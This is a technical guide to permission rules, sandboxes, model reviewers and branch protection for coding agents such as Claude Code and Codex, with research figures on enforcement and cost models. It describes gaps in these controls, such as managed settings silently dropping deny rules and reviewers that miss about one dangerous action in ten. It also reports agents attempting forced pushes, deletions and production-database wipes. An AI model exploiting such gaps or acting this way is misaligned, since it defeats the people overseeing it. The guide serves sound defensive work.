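Claude Code has three types of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching call run without approval, an ask rule requires a person's approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's autumn 2026 documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific. A team that denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, therefore can't make an exception by allowing `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files.

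Suppose a team wants its agent to push most branches freely, get approval before pushing to the main branch, and never force a push. An ordinary push adds commits to a branch on the shared server. A forced push replaces the branch's history with the agent's copy, which can erase commits that colleagues have added. The team could commit these rules to `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
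    "allow": ["Bash(git push origin *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push origin main)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push --force *)"]
  }
}
```

When the model requests `git push origin main`, Claude Code checks the deny rule first. That pattern requires `--force` straight after `git push`, but the command has `origin` there, so it doesn't match. The ask rule matches exactly, so Claude Code asks the developer to approve the command. It doesn't check the allow rule, although `git push origin *` also matches.

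When the model requests `git push --force origin main`, the deny rule matches and Claude Code blocks the call. The developer sees no prompt, so they can't approve the push by mistake.

Agents often join several commands in one line. Claude Code checks each command and refuses the whole line if any of them matches a deny rule, so a rule that blocks `git push --force origin main` also blocks `npm test && git push --force origin main`. An allow rule for one command doesn't authorise the others in the line.

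Some harnesses check rules in a different order. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. With equivalent rules, that agent would push to the main branch without asking. A team that moves its rules to another harness should therefore test a command that matches two rules.

### How settings from several sources combine

Claude Code reads permission rules from several places, which reach different people, as Anthropic sets out:

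| Settings | Where they apply |
|---|---|
| User, in `~/.claude/settings.json` | Every project on one developer's machine |
| Project, in `.claude/settings.json` | Every copy of the repository, once someone commits the file |
| Local, in `.claude/settings.local.json` | One developer's work in one repository |
| Managed | Every machine or account to which the organisation deploys them |

For a setting with a single value, such as the choice of model, managed settings take precedence, followed by command-line options, then local, project and user settings. Permission rules from all these sources are combined. In an example from the University of Maryland lecture, a student, Alice, has allow rules in her user, project and local files, and all of them apply to her. Her teammate Bob gets only the project's rules when he copies the repository. The project file also denies access to `.env`, which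 contains a database password, and neither student can override that rule with a local allow rule.

Anthropic's documentation states that if any level denies a tool, no other level can allow it. An organisation's managed settings therefore cannot lift a deny rule set at another level, although the lecture implies that they could. A developer's personal deny rule likewise overrides the project's allow rule. This protects deny rules from casual changes but also makes them harder to relax later.

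There are two exceptions. If the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, a mod (an add-on that can take part in permission checks) can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. Claude Code also ignores the permission rules in user, project and local files, including deny rules, if an organisation turns on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. Before turning it on, an administrator should copy the ban on forced pushes into the managed settings.

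A repository from a stranger could contain allow rules that give the agent dangerous permissions. Claude Code therefore applies a project's allow rules only after the developer agrees to trust the folder. It applies deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

### Managed settings

An organisation can deliver managed settings from Anthropic's servers, through the software that manages its computers, or as a file in a system folder. Anthropic ranks these sources in that order, from highest to lowest priority. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain.

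This default can disable a block without anyone noticing. Suppose an organisation uses a settings file on every machine to deny forced pushes. Later, an administrator sets a default model in Anthropic's web console. The console's settings now take precedence over the file, so Claude Code stops applying the deny rule and shows no warning. Anthropic lists some settings that Claude Code reads from every administrator-controlled source, including certain sandbox restrictions, but the list doesn't include deny rules.

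The `/status` command shows which source Claude Code used and which it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"` in the highest-ranked source to combine the rule lists from all sources. Merging also adds allow rules from lower-ranked sources, so Anthropic advises organisations to use it only if administrators control every source.

Claude Code's managed settings also don't reach every session. A cloud session that runs on Anthropic's machines can't read a file on the developer's laptop, so the organisation has to deliver that session's policy from the server. The settings don't affect agents from other vendors either. Codex has its own equivalent, `requirements.toml`, a file in which administrators can enforce restrictive command rules.

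### Codex rules that carry their own examples

Codex's execution policy decides which commands can run outside its sandbox. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Rules* described the feature as experimental. Each rule gives the beginning of a command and one of three decisions: `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. When several rules match, Codex applies the most restrictive one. The ban on forced pushes could look like this:

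```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push", "--force"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "This can erase colleagues' commits. "
                    "Push to a new branch instead.",
    match = ["git push --force origin main"],
    not_match = ["git push origin main"],
)
```

The last two fields contain examples of commands the rule must match and commands it must not match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, so it can catch a mistake in the rule before the rule is needed.

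If someone writes the pattern as `["git push", "--force"]`, no command will match, because Codex compares the pattern with a list of separate words that begins with `git`, then `push`. A deny rule that never matches produces no error during normal work, so the team might discover the mistake only after losing commits. With the examples in place, `git push --force origin main` fails to match as required, which reveals the mistake.

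The `not_match` example catches the opposite mistake, a pattern that is too broad. If the author shortens the pattern to `["git", "push"]`, the rule also forbids ordinary pushes, and the example fails. Codex checks the examples every time it loads the rules, so they also catch later edits that break the pattern.

The examples test only the cases their author chose. A team can try others with `codex execpolicy check`, which reports the decision for a given command and the rules that matched. Claude Code warns at startup if a deny rule contains an unknown tool name, but not if a valid pattern matches the wrong commands. A team can test a rule against force pushes by asking the agent to force-push in a disposable repository.

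### Reviewers between fixed rules and people

Fixed rules work for actions that a team can name in advance. Traditionally, a person reviews the remaining calls, but a second model can do it instead. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier for this, as the first section described. Codex's Auto-review reviews the agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same, and only the reviewer changes.

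*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used auto-review internally. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone without the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

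These figures measure how much interruption the reviewer prevented, but not how often it was right, and some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues tested its accuracy on invented cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent went dangerously beyond its task, for example by sending data to the wrong place or weakening security. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions planted in the agent's input, though this fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the additional misses were not serious.

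A 90.3% success rate leaves about one dangerous action in ten unstopped. Trębacz and colleagues state that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and their own testers misled it into approving commands. The reviewer also doesn't examine what the agent does inside the sandbox.

A reviewer is therefore useful for requests that nobody anticipated, but a deny rule is better for a known action with severe consequences, because a reviewer may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. A deny rule for forced pushes, for example, blocks them even when the user asks for one.

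### What a sandbox adds

Command patterns miss some indirect effects, because the text of a shell command doesn't reveal everything it will do. Anthropic warns that a rule for shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A sandbox limits what the agent's processes can do, whichever command started them. Suppose a project's clean-up script contains a wrong path and tries to delete a folder in the developer's home directory. The command that starts the script looks harmless, so a deny rule for dangerous deletions might not match it. If the sandbox lets the agent's processes write only inside the project, the operating system blocks the deletion.

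By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that typically limits them to the current workspace, with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had the most extensive safety design of the eleven harnesses they studied, because it combined policy rules, a model reviewer and a sandbox for three operating systems.

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to its built-in tools for reading and editing files, which permission rules govern. A University of Vermont guide warns that shell commands and the built-in tools can reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. A team that wants to protect a folder of passwords should therefore write a deny rule and turn on the sandbox. Claude Code adds the paths from permission rules to the sandbox's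 limits, so one deny rule can cover both.

A sandbox can also reduce approval prompts. When a team turns it on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without asking, even if the team has an ask rule for all shell commands. An ask rule for a specific command, such as the one for pushes to the main branch, still produces a prompt. Slides from UT Austin present what the agent can touch and when it must ask as separate decisions.

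However, a sandbox can't block forced pushes while allowing ordinary ones, since both connect to the same server. It also doesn't protect the files the agent needs to edit, so an agent can still ruin uncommitted work inside the project. A team needs other controls for these cases.

### Credentials and branch protection

The strongest place to stop a forced push is the server that holds the branch. Services such as GitHub and GitLab let an administrator protect a named branch. When a push arrives, the server checks whether the new version of the branch still contains all the old commits, and rejects a forced push that would discard any. Ordinary pushes pass because they only add commits.

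The server enforces branch protection without examining the command, so the protection applies however the command was written and whether Claude Code, Codex or a person at a terminal ran it. It is also more precise than the deny rule in the earlier example. That rule also blocks force pushes to a developer's own branch, which are often used after tidying commits and are usually harmless, while branch protection can be limited to the main branch.

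Restricted credentials also block actions. If the agent's access token can only read a repository, the server rejects every push, and if its database account can only read customer records, the database rejects attempts to delete them. In the PocketOS incident, a token limited to the staging environment would have protected the production database without any rule about deletion. *Claude Code admin controls*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI, recommends enforcing limits through restricted credentials and repository controls.

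These controls fail if the agent works under a powerful account. Many services let administrators override branch protection, so an agent that uses an administrator's token may be able to override it too. The team should give the agent its own account and test the block with that account. To test it safely, the team can create an empty branch with the same protection as the main branch and try to force-push to it.

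Like the gate in Dhuri's experiment, external controls still only stop what their owners thought to restrict.

### How enforcement layers compare

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several places to enforce a rule. The paper's own system, also called ActPlane, puts rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It monitors the programs an agent starts, the files they use and the network connections they make. It also records earlier events, so it can enforce a rule such as "no commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit". A command pattern can't enforce that rule because it checks one command at a time.

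The researchers took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 repositories. For each rule, a coding agent produced five traces, which are records of realistic work. Two traces followed the rule but came close to breaking it or appeared to break it. The other three broke it, one directly and two indirectly. The researchers replayed each of the 190 traces, let an agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the result.

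ActPlane was compared with a language model that reviewed each tool call, with text patterns like those in Claude Code's hooks, and with FIDES, which tracks how information moves between tool calls. ActPlane was also tested without the messages that explain a refusal.

| System | Violations missed (of 114) | Compliant work wrongly stopped (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reviewing each call | 70 | 28 |
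| Text patterns | 76 | 28 |
| FIDES | 73 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 87 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 28 | 18 |

"Missed" violations include some that were detected, because Zheng and colleagues counted a violation as resolved only if the agent returned to following the rule. ActPlane detected about the same share of violations with explanations as without them (77.2% and 75.4%), but without them the agent changed course after only 31.4% of detections. The other three systems detected between 34% and 40% of violations.

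Explanations may also account for the difference in wrongly stopped work. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of ActPlane's 18 errors to rules that were too broad, yet the version without explanations made only one such error. Agents may be more likely to abandon acceptable work after a clear message and to try again after an unexplained error, but the published results don't settle this.

The benchmark's mix of violations favours ActPlane. Two-thirds were indirect, which a system in the kernel can detect but a check on tool calls often can't. All the systems performed similarly on direct violations, which may be more common among real agents. Text patterns blocked 28 of the 76 compliant traces (37%), but these traces were unusually difficult, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. The ranking held when the researchers repeated the test with another model, but nobody outside the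 project has confirmed it.

ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32 active rules, and demanding software builds by up to 8.4% with 100 rules. Its main limit is the kind of rule it can enforce. In a wider sample of 1,361 rules from 64 repositories, only about 45% concerned events that it could observe and block. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, which a linter is better suited to check, and 17% were about things like explaining a decision clearly.

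### What blocks cost

A false block does the most harm when nobody is available to correct it. In a test of 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, and some of that work may have been lost.

Explaining why an action was refused reduces this problem. Codex can include a rule's `justification` in its rejection message, and OpenAI recommends naming an alternative in the justification. In OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

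Replacing a block with a prompt has a drawback too, because people stop reading prompts they see too often (approval fatigue). In the sample from Trębacz and colleagues, about one action in 14 would have needed approval, and the reviewer denied about one request in 100. If its judgement was right, a person would have approved around 100 requests for each one worth refusing. The University of Maryland lecture calls this habit of clicking "yes" a security failure in its own right.

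Approval fatigue also leads people to remove the controls. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users switched to a mode with no sandbox, and that a sizable minority within OpenAI allowed every command that began with `python`, which can do almost anything on the machine. Both choices are less safe than a small set of narrow allow rules. A team can search its session logs for commands that people always approve, such as running the tests, and allow only those. The remaining prompts are then rare enough for people to read carefully.

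The last drawback is false confidence. A long list of denied commands covers only what the people who wrote it anticipated, but it can look complete. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, text patterns left 76 of 114 violations unresolved, even though every rule had a pattern. A team that believes its deny list protects the main branch may not set up branch protection.

The rule record should state the harm the team wants to prevent and which control prevents it. For forced pushes, the harm is losing commits on the main branch, and the control is branch protection on the server. The deny rule in the harness is still useful because it stops the attempt earlier and can direct the agent to an alternative. But if the record names only the deny rule, the team has blocked just one form of the command and may still lose commits.

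## Choosing a rule's level and deciding when to raise it

A ban on forced pushes could be a line in AGENTS.md, a hook that warns the agent, a deny rule or branch protection on the server. Stronger controls prevent more violations, but they take longer to build and can stop acceptable work. A team can choose a level by answering four questions about each rule:

1. Can a program decide, from the facts available to it, whether an action breaks the rule?
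2. How bad is one violation, and can anyone undo it?
3. How often does the situation arise?
4. How often would a block be wrong?

If no program can decide, the rule stays as guidance or goes to a person for review. If a program can decide and a violation would be irreversible, the team should start with a hard block. For everything else, the choice depends on cost, which the frequency and the rate of false blocks help to estimate. These are typical answers for four rules:

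| Rule | Can a program decide? | One violation | How often it arises | False blocks | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never force-push to the main branch | Yes, the server sees which commits would disappear | Colleagues may lose work for good | Rarely | Almost none | Hard block |
| Do not disable tests | Mostly, from the changed lines | A bug may reach users, but the change is easy to reverse | Weekly | Some | Automated check that must pass before a merge |
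| Run the relevant test file before committing | Yes, from the session log | Half an hour of repair | Every commit | A few | Guidance, plus a check if agents break it often |
| Keep the design simple | No | The code gradually becomes harder to change | Every task | Many | Guidance and human review |

### Answering the four questions

An automated check works only if it has the information needed to evaluate an action. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and recompiles the project, but the project's Makefile determines what it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two projects in which an agent proposes this command. In one, it deletes only the `build/` folder, and in the other, it deletes the source code and the repository's history. Pattern matching on the command alone can't distinguish the two cases.

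Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container without network access, records what the command changes, and gives a summary to a model that allows or blocks the command. After a block, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, and on 102 safe copies with the same request and command. A model given the conversation and the command, but not the effects, blocked 61.8% of the safe copies. When given the observed effects, it blocked 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary work, where few tools have hidden effects. Still, a team should consider whether a check on a command's effects could decide before concluding that no program can.

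A team can judge how bad a violation is by estimating how long the repair would take and whether anyone would notice in time. Developers already make rough judgements of this kind. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files.

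An agent with read-only access can still do irreversible harm by reading a password and sending it somewhere. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent its file changes after each command so that it can undo them. On a benchmark that included leaks, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, about the same as with no approval step (19.7%), partly because nobody can take back a password once it has left the machine. Making an action reversible, where possible, may be better than blocking it. Railway made deletions through its API reversible by delaying them for 48 hours.

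To measure frequency, the team should count how often the rule applies, whether or not the agent follows it. Each check in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* has a precondition that identifies these cases. A precondition that is too broad exaggerates the frequency, and one that is too narrow hides violations.

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate check can make more false blocks than correct ones. If a rule applies 200 times a month and the agent breaks it twice, a check that catches 90% of violations and wrongly stops 2% of acceptable actions would make about 1.8 correct blocks and 4 false ones, so roughly two blocks in three would be wrong. If the agent broke the rule 40 times a month, the same check would make about 36 correct blocks and 3 false ones.

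### Matching the precision of a rule to its enforcement

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) offers a framework for the same choice. Baracaldo, an IBM researcher, wrote it in September 2026 to accompany a USENIX Security conference talk. The framework places each policy on two scales, with its definition ranging from fuzzy to strict and its enforcement from soft to hard. Hard enforcement is deterministic, like a database's access controls, while soft enforcement relies on a model, so it can't guarantee a result.

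| | Soft enforcement | Hard enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | A prompt asks the model not to delete the database: avoid | Access controls refuse the deletion: preferred |
| Fuzzy definition | A trained model looks for hateful speech: suitable | No region described |

Baracaldo calls the top-left combination "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for the database deletion in the Replit incident. It is appealing because anyone can write a prompt for any policy. The framework also has an intermediate region, in which software splits a complex instruction into small steps and verifies the model's work on each. Baracaldo announces five regions but describes only four. A third dimension is where in the system enforcement happens. Baracaldo recommends several layers of protection and warns against using a model to guard itself.

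The framework helps teams find strict rules that exist only as text. Adobe's *Harness Components*, a guide to setting up repositories for agents, tells teams to keep non-negotiable constraints in a file called INVARIANTS.md, apart from everyday guidance. One such constraint is that all credentials must go through a particular password vault. The separate file makes it easier to see which rules need strong enforcement, but it is still text. The vault rule remains Pretty Please enforcement until the team adds a control such as a scan for passwords in the code.

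The scales don't settle every choice, however. In this framework, "hard" describes how reliably a mechanism produces its result, not whether the agent has to obey it. A linter gives the same result every time, but the agent can ignore its warning. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can block an action, but its decisions may vary. A strictly worded rule can also be difficult to enforce. For example, a ban on deleting source files would be difficult to enforce if the check had access only to the command `make clean`, which doesn't show what will be deleted.

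The framework also doesn't consider whether a hard mechanism is worth the effort. Baracaldo recommends one wherever the definition supports it, which would include a naming convention whose violations take a minute to fix. Whether such a rule deserves a check depends on how often agents break it.

### A cost model

Suppose a rule applies on 200 occasions a month and each violation takes up 30 minutes of someone's time. If agents break the rule at a rate *p*, violations under guidance alone take up 200 × 30 × *p* = 6,000*p* minutes a month. If the team adds a check that stops 90% of violations, and false blocks and upkeep take 100 minutes a month, the remaining violations take up 600*p* minutes and the total is 600*p* + 100 minutes.

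| Violation rate | Guidance alone, minutes a month | Guidance and the check, minutes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 106 |
| 1.85% | 111 | 111 |
| 5% | 300 | 130 |
| 18% | 1,080 | 208 |

The two options break even when 5,400*p* = 100, at a violation rate of about 1.85%, or nearly four violations a month. Below that rate, the check is a net loss. The last row uses the violation rate from the earlier `pytest` example, in which the agent followed the rule in 82% of sessions. At that rate, a check would clearly be worthwhile.

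In general, the break-even rate is *c* / (*e* × *N* × *L*), where *c* is the time the check takes each month, *e* is the share of violations it stops, *N* is the number of occasions per month and *L* is the time lost per violation. If each violation wastes 2,400 minutes, a full working week, the break-even rate falls to about 0.023%, which is one violation in roughly 4,300 occasions, or one every 22 months.

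Measurement can settle the choice only for the less severe violation. A team that observes no violations in about 204 independent occasions can conclude, using the Wilson interval, that the true rate is probably below 1.85%. At 200 occasions a month, that takes about a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.023% would take about 16,600 occasions without a violation, or nearly seven years, and the model would probably have changed several times by then. Good compliance so far is therefore not enough reason to rely on guidance when a violation could cause a severe loss.

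### What the model leaves out

The assumption that a check stops 90% of violations may be optimistic. In Sharma's test, ContextCov reduced the share of final patches with a violation by about 65%. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect on 19 tasks drawn from one developer's past corrections to coding agents. Across six models, average compliance was 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt and 70.1% with scoped rules and checks, so violations fell by about a third. Both experiments covered many rules at once, and a single well-tested check could do better. The break-even rate in the 30-minute example rises to 2.6% if a check reduces violations by 65%, and to about 5% if it reduces them by a third.

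The model also leaves out the time needed to build the check. Four hours of work spread over a year adds 20 minutes a month and raises the break-even rate to 2.2%. Running checks can also slow the agent. Sharma's agents averaged 422 seconds per task with ContextCov and 328 without it, although they were running dozens of checks. This delay may matter if a developer is waiting for the agent, but it hardly matters if the agent works in the background.

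Approval fatigue is another omission. In 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed, the agent's actions were approved automatically. If one noisy rule leads a developer to turn off every prompt, the harm is far greater than the minutes spent on that rule.

Finally, the model uses averages, so it treats one loss of 2,400 minutes as equal to 80 losses of 30 minutes. But a company can recover from 80 small delays more easily than from the permanent loss of its customers' data. Some losses, such as a leaked password, are also hard to express in minutes. The model therefore suits reversible violations, while an irreversible one may justify a block even when the average loss looks small.

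### When to raise a level

If the rule record lists the conditions for raising a rule's level next to those for lowering it, the decision is less likely to depend on how annoyed people are after a bad session. Three events are good triggers for raising the level.

One reason to raise a rule's level is that the agent breaks the rule again after the team has fixed its wording. The team should first confirm that the harness loaded the new text and that no other instruction conflicts with it. The rule may also be at fault, like the idempotency line in Dhuri's experiment. If the wording is clear and the agent received it, further rewriting is unlikely to help much. Zhou and colleagues found that giving agents only the relevant rules produced 54.0% compliance, no better than giving them the full list. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

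A single repeat of a violation may be chance. If the true rate were 1.85%, the probability of at least one violation in the next 20 occasions would be about 31%, but the probability of two or more would be only 5%. A team could therefore wait for a second repeat before building a check if each violation wastes 30 minutes, but it should not wait if each one wastes a week.

A team should also raise a rule's level after a near miss that could have done irreversible damage. Suppose an agent tries to delete a production table and fails only because its access token expired that morning, or because a developer happened to read the approval prompt and declined. The team should respond as if the deletion had succeeded and move the rule straight to a hard block. If a block designed to prevent such deletions stopped the agent, the rule's level is already right, although the team may want to find out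 why the agent tried.

The third trigger is a move to unattended work. A rule that worked because a developer was watching needs a stronger control before the first overnight session. Unattended agents may also do more work. If the number of occasions rises from 200 to 2,000 a month and the total time taken up by the check stays the same, the break-even rate in the 30-minute example falls from 1.85% to 0.19%. In practice that time will rise too, because more occasions produce more false blocks, and each one may leave the agent idle until morning. The team should test the check on past work first.

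### Stepwise escalation or a hard block from the start

With stepwise escalation, a team begins with guidance, adds a warning if agents break the rule, and makes the check compulsory if they ignore the warning. This is the right approach when violations do little harm and are reversible. The team avoids building checks it doesn't need, and can see from the warnings how often a block would have been wrong. Osmani skipped some of these steps when he responded to one commented-out test by adding an instruction, a commit check and a reviewing agent at once. That is reasonable when each measure takes a few minutes, but it makes it hard to know later which one is preventing the problem.

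A hard block is the right starting point when a single violation would be irreversible and a program can detect it with few errors. If the rule began as written guidance and was raised only after guidance failed, the block would come after the damage was done.

An approval prompt can give little protection because people often approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for when an agent could act, had to ask or had to stop. They may have chosen "ask" because they wanted to decide case by case, but they approved 133 of the 148 actions the agent carried out beyond its task. The other 15 ran automatically.

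The difficult cases are irreversible actions that a program can't reliably recognise. A database migration, for example, may delete a table on purpose. One solution is to block something simpler, such as access to the production credentials, so that a person has to run the migration. Another is to try the action on a copy. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the command `make migrate` also dropped three tables. Caper ran it in the container and reported that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. Trying a command this way works only if its effects stay inside the container, because a request to a remote service would take effect before the model could block it.

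### Rules that need judgement

Some rules should never become blocks, because no check would capture what they mean. An agent can follow "Explain important trade-offs", but a program that searched for the word "trade-off" would accept a poor explanation and reject a good one that used other words. Zhou and colleagues' system assigns each rule one of four outcomes: a programmed check, a check by a language model, guidance alone, or no use if the rule's meaning is unclear. Before activating a check, the system generates some examples that follow the rule, some that break it and some to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. If the labels or the check's results still disagree with those answers after up to three revisions, the rule stays as guidance or becomes inactive.

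*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* similarly includes checks for 823 mandatory rules but deliberately leaves out 166 that the projects had worded as "should". Wording is a useful but unreliable clue to a rule's level, because a maintainer may write "must" about a matter of taste or "should" about a security hole.

When a rule needs judgement and a mistake would be serious, a person should decide, but a program can make sure they are asked. Under Adobe's guide, people decide on changes that affect security, and linters and formatters handle code style. A team could apply this by having a program detect any change to the login or payment folders and require a security engineer's approval. This will miss some risky changes in other folders, so the instruction file should also tell the agent to flag those.

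Human review works only if reviewers get few enough requests and can see what matters in each one. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes part of the problem to prompts that show a command but not its effects. Reviewers can decide better if they see which files would change, what data would leave the machine and whether the action can be undone.

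## Why strong constraints are hard to remove

A team can turn a rule into a hard block after a single incident, with an afternoon's work. To turn it back into a rule, someone has to show that the danger has passed and may need another team's permission. A block can stay in place after the reason for it has gone, for several causes that have different remedies, so a team needs to find out which ones apply.

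No study found so far measures how often teams delete hooks or deny rules. The claim that blocks outlast written guidance is therefore an inference from how blocks work and from research on instruction files, firewalls and the written rules of organisations.

### How often people delete written rules

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. Maintainers became less likely to delete an instruction as it aged, with the chance halving about every three commits. Two-thirds of deletions happened in commits that removed at least three-quarters of the file. The paper's model implies that about 75% of instructions would never be deleted outside such rewrites.

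Chakrabarti explains this by arguing that maintainers soon forget why an instruction exists, and deleting it without knowing the reason could bring an old fault back. Older instructions were deleted at a lower rate than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if maintainers mainly deleted instructions that had gone out of date. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the explanation but could also reflect a reluctance to delete a colleague's instructions.

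*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) examined changes to the headings in 448 instruction files. Developers added 685 headings for lists of dos and don'ts and deleted 145, a ratio of almost five to one. For headings about tools and agent configuration, the ratio was under three to one. Additions also outnumber deletions in Cai and colleagues' data, but the few changes to security rules were mostly deletions, so even rules on serious subjects can be removed.

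Comparable data on permissions would be hard to collect. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files declared any permissions. About 58% of the files had only one commit, so their history could not include a later deletion. Organisations usually keep their managed settings internal, so outside researchers can't count changes to them.

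### What a block hides and what it records

A working block prevents the damage that would show it is still needed. If a team goes a year without losing a commit, it can't tell from that alone whether its agent no longer attempts forced pushes or the block has stopped every attempt.

The attempts may still be in the session logs, however. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) searched transcripts for the harness's refusal message and found 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) counted refusals in 74 Claude Code sessions on a personal repository. A hook against destructive commands had stopped 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempted forced pushes. A team with logs like these can see that its agents still request the forbidden commands.

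A count of refusals doesn't show how many prevented harm. In 54 of the 64 cases in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, the agent had chained several commands and only one of them contained a guarded term. For example, the harness refused a line that configured and compiled a program because the same line also deleted something. Someone has to read the refused commands to tell which were dangerous.

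Some blocks also leave little evidence of how often they apply. An agent that has no production password may never try to reach the production database, and a sandbox may produce an ordinary "permission denied" error that nobody connects with the policy. A team can check whether missing evidence is keeping a block in place by trying to list last month's refusals and count how often the rule applied. If it can't, it should start logging both before it discusses removing the block.

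### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the logs show no attempts. Let *p* be the probability that the agent tries to break the rule on one occasion. If the occasions are independent, the probability of seeing *n* of them without an attempt is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make such a clean record less likely than one in twenty:

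(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The table applies the formula to the two break-even rates from the previous section, for a violation that wastes half an hour and one that wastes a working week. The last column uses 4.74/*n*, the corresponding bound after one violation.

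| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 200 occasions a month | Trials needed if one violation occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | about 162 | 3 to 4 weeks | about 256 |
| 0.023% | about 13,000 | 5 years and 5 months | about 20,600 |

These counts are lower than the 204 and 16,600 in the previous section because the rule of three allows a 5% chance that the true rate is above its bound, while the two-sided Wilson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

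An agent can be safe enough and still fail the test. If its true violation rate is half the rate to be ruled out, its chance of completing the required trials without a violation is only about 22% (*e*^−1.5). If its true rate is a tenth of the rate to be ruled out, the chance is 74%. A team that removes a block only after a clean run will therefore keep some blocks it doesn't need.

Running the trials with the block switched off would be reckless if a violation is irreversible. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.023% would have a 95% chance of causing at least one loss during 13,000 live trials. The team can leave the block on and count attempts, which adds no risk but takes more than five years at 200 occasions a month. It can also run the trials in disposable copies. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 such short sessions in ten minutes for about $3.55. At the same price and speed, 13,000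 would cost around $1,500 and take three days.

The two assumptions behind the formula are a bigger obstacle than the cost of the trials. One is that the trials are independent, which trials in the same session are not. If each session contains *m* trials and the results within a session have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* trials carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With nine trials per session and a correlation of 0.5, 162 trials count as about 32 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.85% to about 9%. The team can't estimate the correlation from a run without violations, so it has to assume a value or count each session as one trial.

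The trials must also represent the work the agent will do once the block is removed. Running one task 13,000 times gives precise evidence about that task but little about others. Rare situations are easy to miss. Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker, advises administrators to disable an unused rule before deleting it, because the traffic it covers may appear only once a quarter or once a year. Similarly, an agent's clean record from ordinary weeks may not cover a year-end data clean-up. The count of trials also has to restart with each new model version.

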